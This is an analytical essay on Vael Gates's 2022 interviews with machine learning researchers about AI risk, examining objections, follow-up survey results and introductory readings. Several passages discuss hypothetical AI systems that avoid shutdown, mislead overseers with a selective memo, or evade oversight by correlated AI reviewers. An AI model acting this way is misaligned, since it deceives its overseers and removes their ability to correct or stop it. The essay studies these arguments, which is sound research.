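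Age and sector seem to matter little. Of the 68 academics who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments, and the share in industry was slightly lower. If prestige has an effect, it seems most likely to work through exposure to AI safety ideas. Well-known universities are more likely to have AI safety researchers on site, and senior interviewees were more likely to have heard of alignment. Exposure would also explain the result for inference researchers, who were especially likely to have heard of alignment. This is among the strongest correlations between interviewees' characteristics and their answers. The interviews can't distinguish the effect of exposure from the possibility that better researchers recognise better arguments.

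### Present-day failures

Gates asked every interviewee what they thought of two arguments about highly intelligent systems, but never asked whether the bias, brittleness or misuse of existing systems was a good reason to worry about AI. The interviews therefore provide no acceptance rate for that argument, and the evidence has to come from what interviewees brought up themselves.

Almost everyone named a risk when Gates opened by asking about benefits and risks. The answers Gates showed at Stanford include unfairness and bias, but also worries about the field itself, such as academics being pushed out of research or a new "AI winter", a long stall in progress. These answers show what was on people's minds, but not that worrying about biased software made anyone more willing to worry about AGI. In some cases it had the opposite effect, since 17 people said misuse was a bigger problem than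 misaligned AGI.

In *Interview with cvgig*, a present-day failure supported both the neuroscientist's concern about AI and their doubt about AGI. About ten minutes before hearing the misspecified-objective argument, the neuroscientist brought up adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a program gives a bizarre answer where a person would see nothing odd. These made the neuroscientist worry that the systems were "not really doing what we think they're doing". That worry is close to the argument Gates was about to make, and may be why the neuroscientist accepted it so quickly. But the neuroscientist raised the failures in answer to a question about what general AI would still need, and part of the point was that researchers who don't understand their systems will sooner or later get stuck.

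At Stanford, Gates similarly said that many researchers agreed with the misspecified-objective argument partly because such problems already occur. People who work on those problems did accept it unusually often. Of the 17 people labelled near-term safety, 14 accepted the misspecified-objective argument and 12 the instrumental-incentive argument. Despite its name, the label covered long-term safety as well as privacy, security, fairness and interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a trained system). Under the interview-based labels, which separate near-term from long-term safety, five of the six people in near-term safety accepted each argument. This fits the idea that seeing failures every day makes the arguments more believable, but it would also happen if people inclined to worry choose to work on safety, or if safety researchers had heard the arguments before.

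Interviewees accepted the misspecified-objective and instrumental-incentive arguments about equally often. In early 2022 there were well-known real examples of misspecified objectives, like the boat that circled for bonus points, but none of systems avoiding shutdown. If researchers mainly wanted evidence from existing systems, they should have accepted the misspecified-objective argument far more often. The similar rates suggest that many researchers are willing to accept an argument about future systems on its reasoning alone, at least in conversation. The comparison is imperfect, because the instrumental-incentive argument came second and may have benefited from the discussion before it.

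Examples seem to matter more when researchers are asked whether they would work on alignment. Some of those who told Gates they would not said they would first need to see examples of misspecified objectives or instrumental incentives causing risks in current systems. The team lists this among the common reasons for declining, along with having other interests or skills. Gates mostly asked this question of people who had accepted the arguments, so some of those who wanted examples probably already found the reasoning valid.

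The script may have caused part of this demand for examples. Gates introduced the misspecified-objective argument to the neuroscientist with the imaginary CEO AI and described no real system that had gone wrong. Such examples existed for this argument, but Gates had none to offer for the second.

Interviewees also moved easily from the long-term question back to current problems. When Gates asked whether they would work on alignment, some said they already did, meaning work on the safety of existing systems. Of the 41 people who said how their colleagues' views should change, 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 wanted them to have better opinions about AGI. Gates asked about this more often when people seemed passionate about it, so the share of all interviewees who wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety was probably lower than 18 in 41. Those 18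 answers also share one tag that covers both general and specific concerns, so readers can't tell from it whether someone was worried about biased hiring software or a system that escapes control.

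## Why interviewees rejected the arguments or set them aside

Some interviewees thought one or both arguments were wrong. Others thought an argument might be right but had little reason to care, because they did not expect AGI or worried more about something else. Because Gates asked about AGI first, many interviewees had stated their doubts about it before hearing either argument.

### Doubts that AGI will come

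At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 interviewees said that AGI would come and 30 said that it would not. Nine said both, so 21 only denied it. The table counts each person once. The team put anyone who ever gave a very wide range of dates in the row for wide ranges, and put others who gave several dates under the earliest one, so the expected dates look slightly earlier than they were.

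| When AGI will come | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 9 |
| A very wide range of dates | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
| No usable answer | 4 |

The table lists the nine people who said both under the dates they gave. Four of the nine gave a date more than 200 years away, which is almost the same as never. None of the dozen or so natural language processing researchers was in the group that expected AGI within 50 years, although GPT-3, Gates's example of fast progress, came out of their field.

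The most common reason for ruling out AGI, according to *Interviews*, was that people could not see current progress leading to it. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* didn't rule it out, and guessed "50 plus years", but explained this kind of doubt by saying that AI capabilities were growing exponentially and "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". A saturating function rises quickly and then levels off.

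Suppose a measure of capability starts at 1 and doubles every year. After five years it is 32 with no ceiling, and about 31 if it follows a standard S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000. Nobody could use real data to tell these two apart. After ten years the values are 1,024 and about 506, and the difference is obvious. So the neuroscientist was right that ten years of rapid progress didn't show that progress would continue. But the same data don't show that the ceiling is below human ability, which someone would have to believe to rule out AGI.

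The neuroscientist had other reasons to expect AI's abilities to stay limited. Every small advance takes many steps, any of which can fail, and researchers don't understand the systems they build. The neuroscientist also thought general AI would probably need agents with bodies that perceive and learn at the same time, perhaps running on hardware with circuits that behave like neurons. These are guesses about how to build general AI, and another way might work.

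Doubts about AGI are easier to discuss when the doubter explains what would change their mind. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who thinks AI progress has a speed limit, described two such developments in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He would count it against his view if systems learned skills in games that carried over to much more open-ended tasks, or if developers built truly convincing simulations. The neuroscientist's test was less specific, and was basically to wait and see whether the field got stuck.

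Some sceptics also doubt that improvement at one skill spreads to others. A reader commenting under *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, an interview with a machine learning researcher, mostly agreed that making an AI better at coding does not necessarily make it better at anything else. But the reader argued that the case for AI risk doesn't depend much on self-improvement, as long as systems eventually become much more capable than humanity. Even if sceptics are right about coding, they would still have to explain why progress on all the other skills will stop.

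At the other extreme, David Duvenaud told Gates in February 2022 that expensive AI systems might do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well within five or ten years, and that cheap ones might follow five or ten years later. He was not happy about this prospect. He called it the most likely outcome of a skewed distribution and thought the real date would probably be 10 or 20 years later still.

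### How belief in AGI relates to accepting the arguments

The team described believing in AGI as almost a prerequisite for accepting the arguments. Expecting AGI correlated modestly with accepting both the misspecified-objective argument (0.28) and the instrumental-incentive argument (0.27).

Given how many interviewees expected AGI and how many accepted the misspecified-objective argument, a correlation of 0.28 implies that roughly two thirds of those who expected AGI accepted the argument, compared with roughly one third of those who ruled AGI out. The rates for the instrumental-incentive argument are about the same.

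Calling the expectation of AGI "almost a prerequisite" for accepting the arguments is too strong, since about a third of those who ruled out AGI accepted each argument anyway. The team reasoned that most people who accepted the arguments expected AGI, while many who expected AGI rejected the arguments. But most interviewees expected AGI, so this asymmetry would appear even if the link were weak. Nearly nine in ten of those who accepted the misspecified-objective argument expected AGI, compared with almost eight in ten of all interviewees with a clear answer.

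Some link between denying AGI and rejecting the arguments makes sense, because both of Gates's questions were about "highly intelligent systems" and ended with a claim about danger. Someone who thinks such systems will never exist may say no for that reason, without having found any mistake in the reasoning. The 21 people who only ever denied AGI probably account for about 14 of the 40 who never accepted the misspecified-objective argument, and their rejections are the least informative about the argument. The unblinded coding may also have strengthened the link.

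### The interactive walkthrough

The team turned the interviewees' objections into an interactive walkthrough for a technical audience and launched it in 2023 with a post called *“AI Risk Discussions” website*. Lukas Trötzmüller wrote the walkthrough with help from Gates. Its chapters cover when general AI will come, each of the two arguments, how AI might be dangerous, and working on safety.

In most chapters, the reader sees an argument and says whether they agree. Someone who disagrees can choose from a list of objections, read an article with possible counterarguments, and say whether these are plausible. The design copies the interviews and shares a weakness with them, since only people who disagree get counterarguments. Not all the objections came from machine learning researchers. Trötzmüller had also interviewed 22 people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the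 most effective ways of doing good, chosen because they were sceptical about AI risk or about working on it.

Trötzmüller himself had reservations about the rigor of some of the arguments. He and Gates also wondered whether giving people a lot of text against their views might make some of them more resistant. They were probably right to worry, since people reading a web page can't explain that their objection is different from the one it answers.

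### Objections to the misspecified-objective argument

*Interviews* lists five common reasons for rejecting this argument, one of which is that engineers will solve the problem in the normal course of development. The team warned that it had applied this tag to very different answers. The basic idea is sensible, because a company can't sell a system that ignores what its customers want, so it has a commercial reason to fix misalignment whenever it appears. The neuroscientist expected something similar for interpretability, which researchers neglect while progress is easy: "once you hit a wall, things come back to interpretability."

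Experience since 2022 gives the objection some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, a researcher described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but did not conclude that the problem was going away.

Commercial pressure pushes companies to fix failures that customers notice, but not systems that perform well for the wrong reasons. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog thought it unlikely that the field would understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that it would know if it had. They blamed competition and the lack of regulation, among other things. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* also claims that safety "will not be solved on its own". People who work on a problem may overestimate how hard it is, but they also see the commercial incentives up close.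 It is still disputed whether the most dangerous failures will show up as poor performance in time to fix them.

Another objection is that humans have alignment problems too. People with selfish or cruel goals run companies and governments, and society has survived them. If a misaligned AI is about as bad as a misaligned person, the damage it can do is limited to what society already lives with.

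Duvenaud made the same comparison but found it alarming. He wondered why people in AI safety didn't talk more about runaway governments, which he thought were already dangerous enough "to permanently ruin human civilization". He thought people had escaped this so far because oppressive governments are incompetent, and that AI will make control easier. He also pointed out that civilisation currently needs people to run it, so a dictator is partly limited by soldiers and clerks who can refuse.

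Copying also matters because it can make many AI systems fail together. If 1,000 firms each employ an accountant who has a 1% chance of being a thief, about ten firms will have a thief, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If the firms replace the accountants with copies of one AI system that has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it steal, the average number of victims is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 firms lose money at once. The objection holds only if AI systems remain as limited, and as different from each other, as people are.

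Other interviewees expected developers to test systems before using them and to catch problems then. Engineers make aircraft acceptably safe this way. Testing doesn't require anyone to understand how the system works inside, as long as bad behaviour appears in the tests.

The neuroscientist was less confident about testing, and complained that people train an algorithm and are satisfied because "it does what I want it to do", without finding out what it is doing. Even extensive testing gives a limited guarantee. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000 under the same conditions. With a million uses a day, that could still mean up to about 300 failures a day. Companies can often accept this if each failure is minor.

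Catastrophic failures are harder to test for because developers need an AI to refuse catastrophically dangerous options but can't safely give it a real one to see what it does. Joe Carlsmith calls this basic problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. In the Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky compares it to the problem facing King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give his daughters before he could see how they would use it. An AI's good behaviour while humans are in control doesn't show how it would behave if they weren't.

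Engineers can fairly reply that tests usually predict real use well, even though the conditions never match exactly. Lear had known his daughters all their lives, and a wiser father might have judged them correctly. The dispute is therefore over whether behaviour in safe tests carries over to situations in which the system could do serious harm. Testing can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In the scenarios of another Cold Takes post, people test their systems and fix the early problems, but this isn't enough, because safety is hard to measure and developers are in a hurry.

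Some interviewees thought that developers wouldn't write an objective that causes dangerous problems. Gates's example of a CEO AI is open to this objection, because real executives have many goals and a sensible designer would include them. The neuroscientist found it ridiculous that a company would tell such a system to maximise profit "rather than maximizing individual happiness".

But the happiness objective has the same problem. The designers can't observe happiness directly, so they might use a staff survey. Suppose eight of a company's ten employees rate their happiness at 7 and two rate it at 2, for an average of 6. The system can raise the average to 7 by dismissing the two unhappy people, without making anyone happier. The designers would presumably notice and forbid this, and the system would then look for another way to raise the average. The argument is that designers can't write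 down exactly what they want, so it isn't enough to reply that they will write it better. A stronger objection is that they don't need to write it down, because a system can learn what people want from examples and feedback. The dispute is then about how well this learning works in unfamiliar situations.

The fifth and last objection is that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Nothing people build is perfect, and a recommender that is slightly wrong about someone's taste in films is still useful. On this view, the misspecified-objective argument shows only that systems will be slightly wrong, which will do little harm. Some people who take safety seriously agree with at least part of this. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* includes the claims that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

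In his favourite analogy for the danger of AI, Duvenaud told Gates that primates built something "very slightly smarter than them, and very slightly unaligned", and now no monkey has any say over the future of monkeys. The analogy is memorable, but it is a weak argument because no primate designed humans, tested them or trained them to be helpful. It therefore doesn't show what happens when the less intelligent party does these things.

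A better reason to worry about small errors is that a system can neglect whatever its objective leaves out. Suppose a city asks an AI to divide its budget between ten services, but the objective covers only nine and omits ambulances. A system that optimises this objective will spend nothing on ambulances, because that money could raise the score if spent elsewhere. A weaker system that only makes small changes to last year's budget would do much less damage. So the objection is right when somebody can see the result and correct it, or when the system only makes small adjustments. People disagree about whether very capable systems would be like that.

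### Objections to the instrumental-incentive argument

Interviewees who rejected this argument mostly thought either that developers would not design a loss function that gave the system a reason to avoid shutdown, or that humans or other AI systems would oversee the system.

When told about the system that hides facts from its operators to increase profit, the neuroscientist said of its design, "I certainly wouldn't do this". There is a good technical case for this objection. If developers reward a translation program separately for each sentence, it loses nothing when they switch it off tomorrow, so it has no reason to stop them. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* even had a reason to leave its switch alone, because it was unsure what the human wanted. Seven interviewees said that one needs to know the type of AGI before discussing its safety, which is reasonable because the argument isn't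 true of every possible system.

But the problem can arise without anyone intending it, as in Gates's memo story. A company that wants an AI to run long projects can't reward it one sentence at a time, and long projects are where the system loses most by being shut down. The objection also depends on the system pursuing exactly what its loss function rewards, but training may give it a slightly different goal.

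Moreover, every developer would have to choose a safe design. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is about 36%. This only matters if one unsafe system can do great harm despite all the safe ones, which not everyone believes. The objection shows that developers can avoid the incentive, but gives much less reason to think that all of them will.

The case for oversight starts from the fact that people already control others who know more than they do. A company's directors understand less about the accounts than its finance department, but they hire auditors and require two signatures. Similarly, another AI system could read the CEO AI's memo and point out what it had left out. Michael Littman, one of the 2022 interviewees, expressed the underlying attitude three years later on a podcast from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. "We're the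 people, we're in charge here," he said. "Programs are not in charge, they're programs" (Amii, 2025).

But people already oversaw the CEO AI in Gates's story and had to approve its plans, and it got its way by writing a selective memo. AI reviewers would help if they made different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of misleading memos. If their mistakes are independent, one misleading memo in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of the memos each reviewer misses fool all three for the same reason, which is plausible when they are versions of one model, at least 50 in 1,000 do.

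The neuroscientist thought that if people ran a large system they didn't understand on limited human feedback, the list of possible problems would be "very very long". Duvenaud worried more about whether people would be willing to act. By the time they realise they can't trust the systems making most decisions, he said, switching them off may cause too much economic damage for anyone to do it. If AI agents acted outside their authorised scope even in tests that people had set up and were watching, that would weaken a confident version of the oversight objection. It is unclear whether overseers will still be able to notice such behaviour, and willing to stop it, as systems become more capable and useful.

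### Other dangers and other people's jobs

Of the 29 interviewees who discussed the two arguments further, 17 said misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misaligned AGI. That count probably understates how many held this view, because Gates didn't ask everyone to compare misuse with misalignment. Duvenaud's main concern was "AI interfacing with our current control and power structures", and he expected it to misinform everyone systematically.

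The case for worrying about misuse doesn't depend on predicting an AI's goals, and plenty of people would like to misuse AI. That is a good reason to work on misuse first, but it doesn't refute either argument. In an online comment, Gates distinguished the power-seeking agent from problems that humanity has experience with and already has some structures to handle, and thought people would need to solve all of them. Misuse is more familiar in this sense because governments have long dealt with dangerous people, but it may still do more harm.

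Eleven interviewees thought AGI was less dangerous than other large risks. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century at 10% and of an AI catastrophe at 5% would rank AI as the smaller danger, but still think it far more dangerous than most people do. The ranking also doesn't determine where one more researcher would be most useful, which depends on how many people already work on each problem and on the researcher's skills. A machine learning researcher can probably do more about AI than about nuclear war.

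The team found that many researchers expected society, the leading AI companies or governments to have rules and safety measures that would keep things under control. The team suggested telling them how much smaller and less well funded the safety community is than the community building the systems. That is a fair reply to these researchers, but it has less force with some other interviewees, who didn't want to work on alignment because they didn't think they were the right people to help.

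The neuroscientist completely accepted the misspecified-objective argument but didn't think computational neuroscience contributed to the problem. They said it would take strong evidence that general AI was near to make them terribly worried. They thought people who understand these algorithms have "in some sense a duty to stand up" to such problems, but then called it "something to get to eventually". Gates agreed that the neuroscientist's field was not the one to worry about. The count of people who rejected the argument doesn't include this kind of disagreement.

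### Paperclips and science fiction

Six interviewees mentioned paperclips, referring to a thought experiment associated with Bostrom in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them, including people. The example combines both arguments, since the goal is badly chosen and the system won't let anyone stop it. It is also open to the objection that nobody would give a powerful system such a silly goal. Five interviewees brought up ideas about AI from the media.

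The team did not apply these tags systematically or publish a comparison between them and people's verdicts on the arguments, so there is no evidence that people who mentioned paperclips or films were more likely to dismiss the arguments. People who know the paperclip story have usually come across the case for AI risk before, and those who had heard of alignment were slightly more likely to accept the arguments. The neuroscientist mentioned Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics while explaining that simple objectives go wrong in large systems, which is similar to Gates's point and to the point of Asimov's stories.

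Littman later treated the subject more playfully. He posed considering a paperclip for a profile by Baek (2025) in *Man + Machine*, which begins with him riding an electric unicycle to the National Science Foundation to try "a little experiment on whether AI might try to destroy humanity". Someone could make this joke whether or not they took the risk seriously. The 83 published transcripts may show what the six interviewees meant by their paperclips.

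## How many changed their views or their work

An interviewee can call an argument valid and then forget it. Two interview questions and the July follow-up provide evidence on whether the conversations had any effect. The interview questions were about changed minds and about working on alignment. The follow-up, five to six months later, covered lasting effects on beliefs and new actions at work.

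| Question | Yes | People with an answer | Share of answers | Share if every missing answer counts as a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind about something | 24 | 58 | 41% | 25% of all 97 |
| Interested in alignment work, with conditions | 13 | 55 | 24% | 13% of all 97 |
| Lasting effect on beliefs | 42 | 82 | 51% | 49% of the 86 emailed |
| New action at work | 12 | 82 | 15% | 14% of the 86 emailed |

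Almost everyone replied to the email, so missing answers hardly affect the last two rows. Missing answers matter a lot for the first two, because Gates tended not to ask those questions of people who seemed unconvinced.

### Changing one's mind during the interview

Of the 58 people who answered, 24 said they had changed their mind, 22 said they had not, and 12 gave ambiguous answers. Gates had asked whether they had changed their mind about "anything", so researchers could say yes if they had moved their guess for AGI from 100 years to 80, or if they had decided that their field was neglecting ethics.

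Gates calls the 41% inflated because they chose not to ask some people. Counting all 39 people without an answer as unmoved gives 25%, but the July replies suggest that this is too low. The table compares people's interview answers with their July answers. The team published these results as rounded percentages and correlations, and the counts are reconstructions that fit them.

| Changed their mind in the interview? | People who replied in July | Reported a lasting effect |
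|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23 | 18 (78%) |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 1 (13%) |
| No | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| No answer | 32 | 16 (50%) |

Half of the people without an answer reported a lasting effect, about the same as the 26 of 50 among people with an answer. Few of them would have done so if most had been impossible to persuade. The most likely explanation is that many answers are missing because the interviews took place before Gates added the question, rather than because Gates chose to skip it with sceptics. The share of people who would have said yes is then probably between 25% and 41%, but the data don't show where in that range.

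Among the 50 people with both answers, the correlation between changing one's mind and reporting a lasting effect is 0.49, with a p-value of 0.0004. The team compared nine main answers with one another, and even across those 36 pairs, a result this strong would rarely appear by chance. Gates concludes that people who talk to researchers can ask at the end of a conversation whether the researcher has changed their mind, since those who say yes are more likely to report an effect months later.

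The correlation could partly mean that some people say yes more readily than others. Suppose half of the interviewees say yes to 85% of the questions a friendly interviewer asks, and the other half to 15%. Their answers to two unrelated questions would correlate at 0.49 even if nobody's beliefs had changed. That is an extreme assumption, and the same people mostly said no when Gates asked about new actions, so a general habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation. People may also have remembered telling Gates that they had changed their minds, and wanted to be consistent.

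Seven of the 19 who said they had not changed their minds still reported a lasting effect. Some of the seven may have changed their minds later, while others may have become more confident in their existing view or more curious about the subject. None of the 19 reported a new action.

### Willingness to work on alignment

Gates asked this question in several ways. Gates asked some interviewees fairly directly whether they would do anything in their work about the risks they saw, and asked others to imagine that they were working on those risks a year later and explain how that had happened. People are likely to answer the second version with a list of conditions.

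The team could classify 51 of the 55 answers. Three people already did alignment research, 13 were interested but attached conditions, and 35 counted as a no. At least five of those 35 didn't clearly refuse, because they thought Gates was asking about safety in general and answered that they already worked on the safety of current systems.

Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. That is reasonable, since "make future AI systems pursue what people intend" is too broad for a doctoral student to start on right away. Those who declined mostly felt that the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other priorities, interests or skills, or were in the wrong position. Some thought they were too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit, and others wanted to see the problem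 in current systems first.

After reviewing the answers, Gates suspected that many interviewees had understood the question more narrowly, as asking whether they had enough freedom to take on a project that was close to their current research and matched their own idea of alignment. For some, that idea was closer to ethics. Gates took from this that recruiters should offer researchers concrete problems related to their current work, not only general philosophical ideas.

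The natural language processing researchers fit this account. They were among the most sceptical of the arguments, and none of the seven who answered the question said they had changed their minds. But four of the six who gave a usable answer about alignment work were interested in doing it, compared with 12 of 45 people in other fields, including the three already doing it. Perhaps language researchers could see more easily how their skills might apply. Six people are too few to establish this, and the team made more than 350 comparisons between people's characteristics and their answers, enough to produce several differences of this size by chance.

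Interest in alignment work also differed little between people who accepted the arguments and people who did not. Of the 37 who accepted the misspecified-objective argument and answered this question, 12 (32%) were interested in alignment work or already doing it. Of the 13 who had not accepted it, four (31%) were interested. Excluding the three people who already worked on alignment, 9 of the 34 accepters (26%) were interested, a slightly smaller share than among the others.

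One would normally expect people who find an argument convincing to be more willing to act on it. Gates originally thought the question about willingness to act measured sympathy, but decided that it didn't, adding that it would probably have followed sympathy a little better if they had asked everyone. Gates asked only about a third of those who had rejected the misspecified-objective argument, presumably the ones who were enjoying the conversation. A researcher can also find a problem interesting without believing that it is dangerous.

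Only five of the 21 people who ruled out AGI answered the question about alignment work, and none of them was interested, which the team found unsurprising. Of the 45 who expected AGI and answered, 16 were interested in alignment work or already doing it. If the five had been just as likely to be interested, there would still have been about a one in nine chance that none of them was.

### The July replies

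The team thought the interviews had gone well and gave part of the credit to the long, one-on-one format. Many participants reported lasting effects, some reported new actions, and 95% replied to the email or to a reminder. Gates was quite surprised by the reply rate and thought 51% was a high figure for a lasting effect.

There is a good case for this reading, because the interviewees were mostly strangers whom Gates had emailed, they had talked for an hour at most, and nearly half a year had passed. Gates talked to the people in the academic study for 57 to 86 hours in total, or five to seven hours for each reported action. Recruiting and analysis took many more hours. If even one or two of the 12 people began a serious project on preventing harm from advanced AI, the interviews would be a good use of a postdoctoral researcher's time.

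It is much less clear what the 12 people did. The question required only a yes or no, and Gates acknowledges that it is hard to know what counted as a "new action". Some people added comments, and those who explained why they had answered no mentioned things like projects and decisions. So at least a few people took "action" to mean something fairly substantial, more than reading a blog post. The 15% is more impressive if the 12 who said yes understood it the same way, but the people who chose to comment may not be typical.

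Gates also found the comments about lasting effects reassuring, because they suggested that many people had something meaningful in mind. The replies of people who already worked on alignment also suggest that interviewees were sincere. None of these people reported a lasting effect or a new action, as one would expect if they had already heard the arguments. If interviewees had been saying yes to be nice, the alignment researchers, who agreed with Gates most, should have been among the most likely to do so.

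### Who reported an effect

Someone choosing whom to talk to in more conversations like these would want to know whether people who accept the arguments are also more likely to report lasting effects and act. The table shows how the 82 people who replied in July had judged the two arguments in their interviews. These counts are also reconstructed from rounded percentages, and anyone without an answer on an argument counts as not having accepted it.

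| Accepted in the interview | People who replied in July | Lasting effect | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments | 30 | 14 (47%) | 5 (17%) |
| Only the misspecified-objective argument | 17 | 7 (41%) | 4 (24%) |
| Only the instrumental-incentive argument | 16 | 11 (69%) | 0 |
| Neither | 19 | 10 (53%) | 3 (16%) |

People who had accepted the misspecified-objective argument were less likely than the rest to report a lasting effect (21 of 47, against 21 of 35) but more likely to report a new action (9 of 47, against 3 of 35). Those who had accepted the instrumental-incentive argument were instead slightly more likely than the rest to report a lasting effect (25 of 46, against 17 of 36) and less likely to report a new action (5 of 46, against 7 of 36).

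The first pattern is easy to explain, but part of the explanation doesn't fit the results for the instrumental-incentive argument. People who found the misspecified-objective argument obvious had little to learn from it, and the team suggested that even unconvinced people had found the discussion intellectually interesting. Those who accepted the argument could also act on it immediately, for example by checking the reward in their own project. People who accepted the instrumental-incentive argument should also have had little to learn from it, yet they reported more lasting effects. The team said it did not know what kind of people the answers on that argument identified.

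It is more likely that there is little to explain. Nine people accepted the misspecified-objective argument and then acted. If Huang and Gates had tagged two of them as rejecting the argument, the rates of action would be 7 of 45 among those who accepted it and 5 of 37 among those who rejected it, or 16% and 14%, and the difference would nearly disappear. Recoding two people would also nearly remove the difference in lasting effects for the instrumental-incentive argument, leaving 23 of 44 against 19 of 38. Errors of that size are quite possible, since many interviewees called the same argument both valid and invalid and there was no independent second coder.

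Gates similarly could not predict whether a conversation would have a meaningful effect by knowing when the person expected AGI or whether they accepted the arguments. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates had expected people with established careers to be more resistant to change. But in the team's analysis, neither seniority nor years since starting a doctorate was significantly correlated with changed minds or lasting effects at the 0.05 level, although the test is weak because the sample included so few professors.

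The oddest result is that none of the 13 people who had said they were interested in alignment work reported a new action in July, although 11 of them replied. The 12 people who did act had either refused alignment work in the interview (7 of the 28 refusers who replied) or had no usable answer to that question (5 of 41).

This could be a coincidence, since all seven actions would fall among the refusers about 8% of the time if interest made no difference. But there are also plausible reasons for it. The interested people had asked for more knowledge, a specific research question or an incentive, and an hour of conversation provides at most a little knowledge. The refusers include people who already worked on the safety of current systems, and for them a new action could be as small as running one more robustness test. Gates suggested that someone might have acted by getting a colleague involved,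 without changing their own research. Either way, counting the people who express interest at the end of such a conversation seems to be a poor way to estimate how many will act.

People who had never heard of AI alignment before the interview were more likely to report taking action afterward. Among those with answers on both points, 10 of the 50 who were new to the term did so, compared with 1 of the 31 who knew it. This makes sense if the interview worked by giving people information, because those who knew the field had less to learn. A gap this large in that direction would appear by chance only about 3% of the time. However, one or two of the team's 36 pairs of main answers should look this strongly related even if none were, so the link is only a reasonable guess.

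The same caution applies to the strongest link between interviewees' characteristics and their July answers, which is between working in computational neuroscience or biology and reporting a new action. Four of the seven people in that field who replied reported a new action, compared with eight of the other 75. The team's p-value of 0.0007 is too low because it relies on an approximation that works badly for such a small group. An exact calculation gives about 0.008, and two or three of the more than 350 comparisons would reach that level by chance.

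### What the follow-up cannot show

Answering yes to "lasting effect" doesn't show which way a person's views moved. The 51% would be the same if all 42 people who said yes had become more worried about advanced AI, or if 17 of them had argued against Gates for an hour and become more confident that the worry was silly. The answer also doesn't show how large the effect was, so a researcher who now occasionally thinks about the off switch counts the same as one who has reconsidered their career. Ratings before and after the interview, like those in Field's survey, would have shown the direction and size of any change.

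The study also had no comparison group. DALL-E 2 and Gato came out between the interviews and the July email, and people who became less sceptical about AGI that spring may have been reacting to those systems. The email asked specifically about the effect of the interview, but people are not very good at working out what changed their minds. Someone who talked about AGI in February and saw Gato in May could easily attribute the effects of both to the interview.

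A fairer test would randomly assign half of the researchers to an equally friendly and well-paid conversation about something else, such as peer review, and then ask everyone the same questions. Some of this control group would probably report lasting effects too, since researchers rarely spend an hour discussing their work with an attentive stranger. If 35% of them did, the arguments about risk would account for 16 of the 51 percentage points. With about 40 people in each group, that difference would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the study would need several times as many interviewees.

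Gates also sent the email themself, and the recipients had some reason to be kind because Gates had paid and listened to them. It is a little rude to answer no to "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", particularly since recipients could answer with a single letter. An email from somebody else, or an anonymous form, would have reduced this pressure with almost no extra effort.

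The demand effect can't be overwhelming, because about half of the people reported no lasting effect and 85% reported no new action. It probably influenced the two answers differently, since beliefs are vague enough that a polite person can find some lasting effect if they look for one, but claiming a new action at work requires having done something. The 15% who reported a new action is therefore likely to be closer to the truth than the 51% who reported a lasting effect, though it is harder to say what the 15% consists of. But people may also forget small actions, or not connect them with a conversation they had in February.

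Later figures from similar conversations have the same problems. Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to get experienced machine learning professionals into technical AI safety research, held one-on-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. *Arkose is Closing* reports that 78% of them said their initial call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is far above the 15% who reported a new action to Gates, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Gates's invitation didn't mention AI safety, while Arkose's calls were openly about getting involved in it, so Arkose probably talked to people who were more interested to begin with. People can also feel that their involvement has accelerated before they have done anything. For an earlier report on its first 161 calls, Arkose had asked participants how much they thought the call would change their involvement, so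 those answers were predictions. In the 2022 interviews, none of the people who expressed interest and later replied to Gates reported having acted on it.

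## The trial of introductory readings

Talking to researchers one at a time takes many hours, so people who want to interest them in AI risk also need texts to send. Gates and Collin Burns, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley, tested eight short pieces on a small group of researchers who had published conference papers. They published the results in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on 28 December 2022.

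About 28 people took part, and all read or watched the same eight pieces in the same order. (A few pieces have 29 or 30 ratings.) They rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. On the liking scale, 1 meant "I hated it", 4 was neutral and 7 meant "I loved it".

The readings were one part of a longer paid survey, and their suggested times add up to three and a half hours. Gates and Burns picked researchers at random, but those who agreed to read that much were probably more patient with the subject than most. Gates and Burns chose short pieces from a long list, using their own judgment of what might work, so they could easily have missed a better text.

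### The eight pieces

The first half hour went to two short essays. In "Of Myths and Moonshine" (2014), Stuart Russell recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Russell also warns that an optimising system often pushes whatever its objective omits to an extreme, as in the example of the city budget without ambulances. In the second, Sam Bowman, who worked on language models at New York University, told colleagues in natural language processing that their research was contributing to powerful technology with possibly catastrophic downsides, and that he was starting a group to work on the problem.

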